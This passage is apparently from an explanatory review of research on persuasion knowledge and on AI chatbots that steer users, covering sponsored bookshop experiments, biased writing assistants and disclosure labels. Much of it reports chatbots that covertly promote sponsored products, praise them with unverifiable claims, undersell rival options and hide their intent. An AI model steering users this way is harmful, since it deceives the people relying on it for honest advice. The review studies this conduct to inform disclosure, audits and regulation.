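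A broader meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), covers studies of persuasion knowledge however it arose. Most of these studies found that it increases coping responses and makes people less favourable to what marketers do, but the results varied considerably. According to a secondhand figure in a blog summary, *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), persuasion knowledge halves the persuasiveness of advertising. An effect larger than that of labels would make sense, since people who have recognised a persuasion attempt should resist more than people who have only been exposed to a label.

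### How much a motive should change what people believe

People who learn of a source's motive should usually believe the source less. The following model, whose numbers are invented, illustrates how much less. Suppose the shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that a sponsored laptop is the best one for her. With probability s, the assistant recommends the laptop whether or not it is the best, because the sponsor has paid for this. Otherwise, the assistant judges the laptop on its merits and is right with probability q. The probability s corresponds roughly to β, the strength of a speaker's push, in the model described at the start.

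If the laptop is the best one, the assistant recommends it with probability s + (1 − s)q. If it isn't, the assistant recommends it with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − q). The two add up to 1 + s. Since the shopper began with even odds, Bayes' rule gives her belief after the recommendation as

belief = (s + (1 − s)q) / (1 + s)

With q = 0.8, a recommendation from an assistant with no sponsor (s = 0) should raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.8. If the sponsor decides the answer half the time (s = 0.5), her belief should rise only to 0.6. If the assistant always recommends the laptop (s = 1), she has learned nothing, so her belief should stay at 0.5.

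Now suppose s is 0.5 and she assumes it is 0. Imagine 200 shoppers like her, and say the laptop is the best choice for 100 of them. An assistant without a sponsor would recommend it to 80 of those 100 and to 20 of the others. The sponsored assistant recommends it to 90 and 60, so 40 more people are sent to the wrong laptop. Each shopper who gets the recommendation thinks it has an 80 percent chance of being right, but only 60 percent of the recommendations (90 of 150) are.

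Checking with a second chatbot can make the mistake worse. Suppose there is an equal chance that a sponsor controls the answers of both chatbots or of neither, and both recommend the sponsor's laptop. A shopper who assumes that neither chatbot has a sponsor treats the second recommendation as independent confirmation, and her belief rises to 0.94. The correct figure is 0.61, barely more than after the first recommendation.

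Her mistake does no harm if the assistant advises against the sponsored laptop. The assistant gives that advice only when it judges the laptop on its merits, so her belief should fall to 0.2 for any s below 1. This is why people find it convincing when a salesperson tells them not to buy something. Too much suspicion can also be harmful. If the assistant has no sponsor but she assumes that s is 1, her belief stays at 0.5 and she ignores good advice.

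In this model, suspicion can't take the shopper's belief below 0.5, because a source that always says the same thing provides no evidence either way. Real resistance can go further. Petty and Cacioppo's participants ended up further from the speaker's position than people who had heard nothing, probably because they had strengthened their own view by thinking of arguments for it. A shopper with no favourite laptop has no view to strengthen. If she also knows too little about laptops to counterargue, her main protection is to discount the source, which she can do only if she suspects that s is above zero.

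### How people acquire persuasion knowledge

Children have to learn that an advertisement is different from a programme, and then that someone made it to change what they want. Eisend and colleagues found that sponsorship labels helped adults recognise advertising (a correlation of 0.300) but barely helped children and adolescents (0.019). Labels also lowered adults' opinions of the brand, while the correlation for minors was slightly positive (0.067, from only eight results). A label presumably works by reminding people of something they already know, so the word "sponsored" does little for a child who doesn't know what sponsors want. An "AI" label can similarly call up existing beliefs about machines.

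Adults keep learning about persuasion. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of a person whose response to telemarketing calls changes over time. Wood and Quinn similarly mention that a telephone salesperson's overly friendly greeting can put people on their guard before the sales pitch begins. After many calls in which the pitch follows the greeting within a minute, people can learn to treat the greeting as a warning.

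People also learn about persuasion by persuading others. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* point out that people switch easily between the roles of agent and target, and carry their knowledge from one to the other. For example, a girl who has praised her father's cooking before asking him for money has some idea why a salesperson compliments her.

In their meta-analysis *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) found a nonlinear relationship between what marketers do and what consumers know about persuasion, so more marketing does not necessarily produce proportionately more knowledge. They note that earlier research had concentrated on individual factors such as age and on cues such as sponsorship labels.

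Experience may also make people more tolerant of persuasion. In the studies of sponsorship labels, the labels did less harm to brands over the years, while their effect on persuasion knowledge stayed about the same. People may have got used to sponsored posts. The older forewarning studies show the opposite trend, with later experiments finding more resistance, so people don't consistently grow either warier or more relaxed.

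In the telemarketing example, the caller's aim becomes clear every time. People would learn much less from a caller who was friendly, gave some advice and hung up, even if the advice served someone else's interest. The fourth step covers whether users of AI assistants face this problem.

### Where it fails against human persuaders

*Informing Consumers about “Hidden” Advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and van Reijmersdal, found that awareness of sponsorship labels was rather low, but that the labels activated persuasion knowledge in people who were aware of them. How long a label is shown can also matter. In *Sponsorship disclosure* (2012), an experiment with 116 people, participants saw a television programme with no label, a three-second label or a six-second label. It was mainly the six-second label that activated persuasion knowledge and, through it, made people think less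 of the brand. Both labels made people remember the brand better, so a short one could help the advertiser.

Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens compared disclosure labels in an eye-tracking experiment with 149 people, reported in *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*. A sentence about product placement together with a "PP" logo worked best, and the logo alone worked worst, because the labels drew different amounts of visual attention to themselves and to the product.

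A skilled speaker can also make counterarguing harder. A textbook chapter from Lumen Learning explains that people who talk fast tend to be more persuasive, partly because they sound more expert and partly because listeners have less time to think of objections. The same chapter notes that people may discount an expert witness paid by lawyers or a celebrity paid to endorse a product. Knowing about the payment can help a listener even when she can't keep up with the argument or find anything wrong with it.

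People also make the opposite mistake of seeing persuasion where there is none. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (2020), a summary of five studies, Khon, Johnson and Hang report that people who are more motivated to make sense of their surroundings detect more persuasion, both real and imagined. Greater ability to make sense of them, however, made people's beliefs more accurate. A general warning to be suspicious could therefore produce more false alarms as well as more correct detections, and in the Bayesian example a false alarm makes the shopper miss good advice.

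People also use persuasion knowledge less when the source doesn't look like a persuader. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa (2017) showed people Facebook posts from either a brand or a celebrity, with or without the label "Sponsored". The label affected the use of persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity. Readers probably knew without a label that a brand was advertising its own product, but the celebrity might simply have liked it, so they learned something from the label. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's laptop is much like the celebrity, because without a label users could take the recommendation for unpaid advice.

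## AI assistants that steer users without being noticed

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes two experiments on chatbots that gave paid advice of this kind. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University ran them in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Participants chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books that people saw to serve as sponsored products.

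### The sponsored bookshop

Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed the sponsored books first. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five matching books, one of them sponsored.

One group's chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. The researchers instructed a second group's chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A third group's chatbot had the same instruction, but the researchers warned these participants that it would promote some books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". They told the last group's chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

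Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
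| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so about 20 percent of people should have picked one by chance. The search ranking had no clear effect. Putting sponsored books first in a chat had a small effect at most, since the difference from search was 4.4 points (95% CI −3.9 to 12.7). The persuading chatbot, however, led about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a different book to choose a sponsored one. The five models did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were.

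The setting made steering easy. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so people in the chat groups learned about them mainly from the chatbot. All five books roughly matched the request, so a reader lost little by choosing the sponsored one. Someone who can read reviews and could waste $900 on a laptop would probably be harder to steer. But a real advertiser would aim its product at people likely to want it, whereas the lottery was not based on people's tastes.

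### What shoppers noticed

Most people who followed the persuading chatbot did not realise that it was steering them. Only 22.3 percent of the people who used it reported any bias, and at least 39 percent chose a sponsored book without reporting any. People had trouble suspecting the chatbot, but those who did usually knew what it was selling, and 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

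People noticed paid placement in search even less. Their detection accuracy was 2.9 percent, close to the 2.3 percent that random accusations would produce, given that 11.7 percent of searchers reported bias and a fifth of the books were sponsored. So unnoticed steering isn't unique to AI, and failing to notice it isn't evidence that people think machines are neutral. They may not look for promotion while choosing a book, like the busy customers in Campbell and Kirmani's research. Searchers also had less to notice because the ranking hardly changed what they chose, although most people missed the chatbot's persuasion even though it had a large effect.

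The figure for the labelled group is harder to interpret. These participants had a warning and could see which books were sponsored, yet 60 percent reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they noticed the label but did not connect it to the chatbot's arguments. But some may have noticed the promotion and not considered it bias, because the chatbot was open about it.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points. The confidence interval, widened to account for ten comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels and warning may have done nothing or may have helped a fair amount. Even a fall of 15 points would leave about 46 percent choosing a sponsored book, twice the rate in search. The unlabelled group also took part about three weeks earlier, so differences in who signed up could explain some of the gap.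 The result is consistent with older research in which sponsorship labels barely changed what people intended to buy. In some of the labelled conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Concealment made the chatbot's selling harder to detect but also less persuasive. The chatbot had to sell less hard to avoid notice, and the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent, still twice the rate expected by chance. A company that wanted to maximise sales would probably prefer a chatbot that sold openly, while one that feared complaints might accept fewer sales to have fewer suspicious customers.

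### Keeping the book or taking the dollar

Participants could then keep the book they had chosen or exchange it for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because those who had faced persuasion valued their books as much as everyone else did.

The same figures may also mean that participants cared little about which book they got. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to an ebook, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. People this indifferent are probably easy to steer towards another book, and they start with little conviction about their choice.

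The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 points among searchers, which could be chance, and by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot had merely shown sponsored books first. It fell by 5.2 points in both the persuasion and concealment groups, and by 5.0 in the labelled group.

Five points is a larger effect than it sounds, because only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the persuasion group, about 152 people had kept theirs, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, now took the dollar instead. Five people switched the other way. This supports the third step of the claim, since learning about the motive made some people reject a choice they had been content with minutes earlier. The large majority still kept their book, perhaps because a book can be a good choice even if someone paid to promote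 it.

The drop in the labelled group is odd, because those participants already knew which books were sponsored. The researchers conclude that participants learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. The debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and people may react more strongly to the word "manipulation" than to "sponsored".

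### The chatbot's words and the shopper's trust

People may have followed the persuading chatbot because they thought it was impartial. Or its descriptions may have made the sponsored books sound better, which could sway someone who had never considered whether the chatbot was impartial.

The experiment partly separates the effect of trust in the chatbot from the effect of what it wrote. All participants used the same interface and had the same reasons to trust the chatbot, but 26.8 percent chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only showed those books first, compared with 61.2 percent when it tried to persuade them. The difference therefore comes from what the chatbot wrote. If trust alone had been enough, many more people would have chosen a sponsored book just because it was shown first.

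The researchers had three other language models classify the tactics in every book description the chatbots wrote, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. The persuading chatbots almost always praised sponsored books. They were 65 percentage points more likely to connect a book to the reader's own tastes if it was sponsored, and 43 points more likely to make impressive claims about its reputation that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, though outright falsehoods were rare.

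How the chatbots treated the other books better predicted what people chose. They added warnings and caveats to these books, or described them in a few flat words. On average, the sponsored book's description was 67 words longer. A reader who asked for a historical mystery might get a warm paragraph about why the sponsored novel suited her, and learn only that its rival was long and slow in places. This may be one reason so few people noticed the steering, since a reader who doesn't know the rival novel can't tell that the chatbot has undersold it.

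These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, and people who were already interested in a sponsored book may have prompted them to sell harder. But the wording accounts for nearly all of the gap between open and concealed persuasion, which shrinks from 20.5 points to 1.7 after adjusting for the tactics and for features such as length.

Trust could still have made the words more effective. A customer might be suspicious of a bookseller who finds fault with every book but one, yet accept the same behaviour from a chatbot. The Princeton experiments had no human seller, but researchers could attribute the same descriptions to one and see whether persuasion raised sponsored choices by less than 34 points. The closest evidence is Boissin and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI label made no clear difference, but people may resist a sales pitch differently from an argument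 about facts.

### Advertising in commercial assistants

Companies are already putting ads in AI products. Google has shown them in its AI search summaries since 2024. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". Salvi and colleagues cite the cost of training and running the models as one reason companies are turning to advertising. Amazon and Walmart have built their own shopping assistants, and even without outside advertisers, a retailer can earn more by steering customers to products with higher profit margins.

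Users can scroll past or block an ad that appears beside an assistant's answer, as they can with ads on a search page, although many people have trouble recognising even those. If a sponsor influences the answer itself, the same model explains the options and promotes the sponsor's product, so users have no separate ad to skip.

The bookshop results suggest that this distinction matters a great deal, because paying for the chatbot's advocacy swayed many people, while paying for first place in the list swayed few. The most valuable promise a provider could make is therefore that advertisers have no influence over what the model writes. The labelled group's results suggest that a promise only to label sponsored products would be worth much less.

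Users could not tell from their own conversations whether a provider was keeping its promise. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, 14.6 percent of people reported bias, only slightly more than the roughly 11 percent who did when there was no persuasion. An outsider would need to see the model's instructions and records of its conversations. Salvi and colleagues therefore propose independent audits of those instructions, along with rules that separate product recommendations from commercial objectives.

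### A plain assistant against the experts

If people trust a chatbot mainly because it seems to be on their side rather than impartial, a warm assistant that knows something about the user should be more persuasive than a plain one. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants read about Harborview, an imaginary city that planned a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed it to argue that the experts were exaggerating the risks.

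Every version of the assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments. The warm version praised participants' questions and added emojis. The personalized version related the arguments to each participant's work, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might have read about flood barriers in terms of hospital staffing. A third version did both, and the plain version did neither.

The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personalization alone weakened the effect by about 7 points. The version with both was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be chance.

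This pattern needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The 95% confidence intervals for the two 7-point differences run from less than 1 point to nearly 14. The experiment was too small to detect effects of this size reliably, and significant effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimates. The participants' decisions showed no clear difference between versions. In each group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

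Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have signalled an intent to persuade. If so, a plain assistant would be persuasive because it doesn't seem to be trying to persuade, much as the claim's second and third steps predict. But the researchers did not ask whether the assistant seemed manipulative, and they offer other explanations that don't involve motives. The emojis may have made the assistant look less competent. The personalized answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words were analogies that gave no further reason to reject the budget.

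Trust explains little of the result. Neither warmth nor personalization detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow an assistant because they trust it. However, the researchers measured trust only after the decision, when people might have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done.

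The paper also suggests that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but the experiment can't support this. The assistant always spoke after the experts, who had no chance to reply. No group heard the counterarguments from a person, or thought again without hearing any. Most participants had never considered flood barriers before, so a second opinion from almost anyone might have changed many minds. The experiment is more useful as evidence that an assistant doesn't need charm or personal knowledge to be persuasive.

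### Writing assistants with opinions

A writing assistant offers to finish the user's sentence rather than openly giving advice, which should give the user even less reason to think about persuasion. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model generate arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

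People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the position its suggestions supported in a given sentence. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable model said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical model had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

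Accepting text to save effort can't explain all of the model's influence. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent fully written by the model. The model had more influence on people who finished quickly, as one would expect if some were saving effort, but it also influenced those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences.

Few participants said the suggestions were slanted. Of those the model agreed with, 10 percent denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30 percent of those it disagreed with. People seem to notice a slant more readily when it goes against their views, which would leave them least protected from an assistant that pushes them further in a direction they already favour. However, the researchers identified who agreed with the model by asking participants afterwards what they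 had thought beforehand, and the assistant had already affected some of those answers. The question also combined balance with reasonableness, so a participant who noticed that every suggestion praised social media might still have agreed because the suggestions seemed reasonable.

Even when the assistant contradicted them, only 15 percent of people said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. This fits the idea that they were influenced by a source they trusted, but Jakesch and colleagues consider other explanations. The model may have supplied arguments that people hadn't thought of, but then its influence should have grown as the post went on, and instead it was present from the first sentence. The act of writing may also have changed people's minds. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing what they do, so someone who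 has just written three sentences in praise of social media may conclude that they like it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone who saw the model's arguments also wrote with its help.

### The same arguments as a list

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison between writing with an AI's suggestions and reading its arguments. In the first of two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help, and a control group wrote without the suggestions or the list.

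People who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. Both groups saw the AI's arguments, so the interface must have added to the effect. It might simply have made people read more carefully, because a list is easy to skim, whereas a suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence.

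About 30 percent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. The simplest version of self-perception theory, in which people come to believe the text they have accepted, does not easily explain this, though the suggestions could still have influenced what these people wrote in their own words. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. Besides self-perception, she mentions that people may have adjusted their stated opinions to match their essays, or that spending several minutes with one side's arguments may have made those arguments come to mind more easily.

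The second experiment used politically slanted suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. On each topic, the suggestions leaned either liberal or conservative. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes someone who typed "In my view," and got the suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who saw the suggestions moved towards the model's position, while the control group's did not. Because the researchers had measured opinions beforehand, the experiment is better evidence of a real change than the 2023 survey.

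According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced them.

The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. If people had followed the suggestions because they thought the source was neutral, learning that it was biased should have made some difference. This is evidence against trust as the main explanation, and for the influence of the arguments and the interface.

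The strength of the experiment as evidence depends on what the warnings said, and the reports differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, which agrees with what Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American. Scientific American itself describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice about mistakes concerns competence, so someone who reads it could still believe that the assistant is impartial. None of the three reports mentions telling participants that somebody wanted to change their minds, so the experiment is a weaker test of what happens when people learn of a motive than it first appears.

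A writer may also be too busy to use a warning, like the distracted participants in Wood and Quinn's review, because composing an essay while suggestions keep appearing leaves little time to argue against them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning next to each biased suggestion would work. In the bookshop, "Sponsored" labels appeared next to the promoted books, but more than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a promoted book. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, a precaution that doesn't depend on noticing bias.

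## What changes when users are told it is an AI, or told what it wants

A warning about a chatbot can tell users that they are dealing with an AI (identity disclosure). It can also tell them what someone has instructed the AI to make them believe or choose (intent disclosure). If people lower their guard because they see no motive, identity disclosure shouldn't make them more careful and might even relax them further, while intent disclosure should make them resist.

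### Labels that name an AI

Isabel Gallegos of Stanford University and her colleagues tested whether naming the author of a written message changes how persuasive it is in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as importing cheaper drugs or letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an "expert AI model" had generated the text, told others that a "policy expert" had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

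Support for the policies moved by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no clear difference. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% CI −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 compared with the human label (95% CI −2.9 to 0.8). Readers also found the message about equally accurate under every label.

This is a reasonably strong test because the label changed what many readers believed. Without a label, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, compared with about 95 percent with the AI label. If believing that an AI wrote the message changed a reader's support by 3 points, the label would change average support by about 1.9 points, because it convinced an additional 64 percent of readers. That is close to the edge of the confidence interval, so the true effect of the belief is probably no larger than about 3 points in either direction.

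Both labels claimed expertise, however, and a plain "AI-generated" label might work differently. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Unlike readers overall, older readers were about 3 points less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one, although age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined.

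A label can lower a source's credibility without making its message less effective. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, recruited 480 American smokers and showed most of them a message by ChatGPT about lesser-known harms of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. Readers rated the source as more credible when it was labeled as a group of experts, but the label had no detectable effect on how risky they thought smoking was.

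Some studies have found that an AI label reduces persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. The chatbot that discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories also changed people's minds less when they knew it was an AI. These results differ from Gallegos's, but neither set supports the idea that a machine label makes people lower their guard.

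Labels on images have a clearer effect. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the main claims of posts with AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flooded street is good evidence of a flood only if it shows a real street, so learning that an AI made it removes most of the evidence. An argument for importing drugs doesn't depend on its author in the same way, at least if its facts are correct.

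### One chatbot with three introductions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch of National Taiwan University and Andreas Jungherr of the University of Bamberg directly compared disclosing that a chatbot is an AI with disclosing its intent. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults gave their opinion on one of 60 policies, talked to a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then gave their opinion again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to disclose that goal.

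The control group saw an ordinary chat window. Before chatting, a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.

For the remaining participants, the researchers added to the card, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." They also named the position it would argue for, described its method, explained that it had been instructed to hide its goal, and quoted its instructions. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments.

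| Average result | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support for the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
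| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The figures below the first row are estimates from the researchers' statistical models for a person who started out neutral on the policy.

The AI label had practically no effect on persuasion. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the difference from the control group was 0.06 points (90% CI −2.0 to 2.1). The intent card cut the change in opinion roughly in half. People who saw it moved 6.8 points less than those who saw only the AI label (95% CI 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

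One likely reason the AI label did nothing is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30 percent of the control group remembered seeing a label that hadn't been there. Nearly everyone who did see the label remembered it. The experiment shows that reminding people they are talking to an AI has little effect, but not what happens when they first find out. The experiments by Gallegos and by Boissin and colleagues are better evidence on that question. In the second, introducing a chatbot as an "expert" instead of an AI made no clear difference.

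### How people responded to the intent card

The intent card made people more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them. Persuasion knowledge, measured with questions such as whether people had been aware of the attempt while chatting, was 0.71 points higher than with the AI label alone (d = 0.49).

People who saw the card also argued back more. They reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thinking of information that contradicted it. About 15.5 percent wrote a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" at least once, compared with 7.1 percent of the control group. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, so the card did not work by making people leave the conversation.

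Anger stayed low in every group, and the small increase with the intent card could be due to chance. This fits Wood and Quinn's conclusion that warnings work mainly by prompting counterarguments, not by annoying people. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions only after people had given their final opinion, so people who noticed that they hadn't changed their minds might have concluded that they must have been thinking of counterarguments.

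The card reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, about half its effect on persuasion knowledge. Both effects are about as large as those Eisend and colleagues found for sponsorship labels on ordinary advertising. The measures aren't identical, but people seem to treat a chatbot's stated motive much as they treat an advertiser's.

People who saw the intent card also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and agreed more that organisations using them were untrustworthy or should be held publicly accountable. The AI label alone had no such effect. A campaign therefore has reason not to volunteer its intentions, since doing so would change fewer minds and lose it some goodwill.

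### Why the result is hard to apply to a hidden sponsor

The researchers presented the conversation to every group as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the control group had a good hint about the motive. Its average persuasion knowledge was 4.63, above the midpoint of 4, and its members still moved 12.6 points. People can evidently suspect that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and be persuaded anyway. This counts against a simple version of the third step, in which resistance begins as soon as people recognise a motive. The milder version still fits the results, since stating the motive explicitly produced considerably more resistance.

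A shopper whose assistant has a hidden sponsor gets no such hint. An intent card would tell her more than it told these participants, so it might reduce persuasion by more than half. It might also have a smaller effect, because she still needs help choosing a laptop. To find out, researchers would have to present the chatbot as an ordinary assistant and reveal the sponsor only to some users.

The intent card also combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People may have resisted mainly because they learned that the chatbot would hide something from them. If so, a disclosure from a more honest campaign would be less effective, because it would have no concealment to reveal. Testing cards that state only the goal would show how much knowing the goal protects people.

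Only 79 percent of the people who saw the intent card remembered it correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the card reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who did, assuming it had no effect on the others. That assumption is debatable, because people can become more cautious after reading a warning and later forget what it was about.

Some of the reduction may also come from people underreporting how much their opinions changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. The extra disagreement in the chats suggests that at least some of the resistance was real, but a follow-up weeks later or a measure of behavior would be stronger evidence.

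Resisting the chatbot may not have helped these participants. The researchers used AI models to check 12,681 of its factual claims and rated 95.7 percent as accurate, so the intent card mostly made people resist true information. Resistance can still be sensible, because a chatbot that argues for a tax cut can choose ten true facts in its favour and leave out ten against it. A listener who knows this should discount the facts she hears, but she could discount them too much, and the experiment can't show how much discounting was right. A health service that disclosed its aim of increasing vaccination might lose some of its influence in the same way.

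### People's opinions of AI campaigning

In a real campaign, people could also refuse to talk to the chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom how they would react to being contacted by a campaign. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign on the opposing side. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

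People in both countries rated the contact worse on seven-point scales when its stated aim was to persuade, and also when it used AI.

| Effect on | Persuading instead of informing, US | Same, UK | AI instead of a human, US | Same, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
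| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

People seem to object to AI and to persuasive intent for different reasons. Persuasive intent mostly made them feel that someone was threatening their freedom to decide. AI had a much smaller effect on that feeling but reduced acceptability just as much. In an unplanned analysis, AI increased agreement that campaigns should not operate this way more than persuasive intent did.

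The experiment varied the motive and the messenger separately, so it also gives some evidence on whether people excuse a persuader for being a machine. In the US, the aim of persuading increased perceived threat by about 0.96 points with a human campaigner and 0.79 with a chatbot, compared with 0.92 and 0.67 in the UK. Chance could explain the gap between human and chatbot in either country, and even if the gaps are real, most of the effect remains with a chatbot. People who know about a motive therefore seem to hold it against a machine nearly as much as against a person.

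The researchers had expected people to react especially badly to a chatbot designed to persuade them, but found no sign of this. In the UK, the disadvantages of using AI and of trying to persuade partly overlapped on four of the six measures, so using AI did relatively more harm to a campaign that only wanted to inform people than to one already unpopular for trying to persuade them. This is awkward for organisations hoping to use chatbots for neutral civic information.

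Few people were keen to take part under any description. Average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, both below the midpoint, and AI made no detectable difference to it. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human. But participants were imagining contact with a political opponent, which is very different from asking an assistant for help, so they could easily have a low opinion of campaign chatbots and still trust the assistant they use at work.

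### What EU law requires

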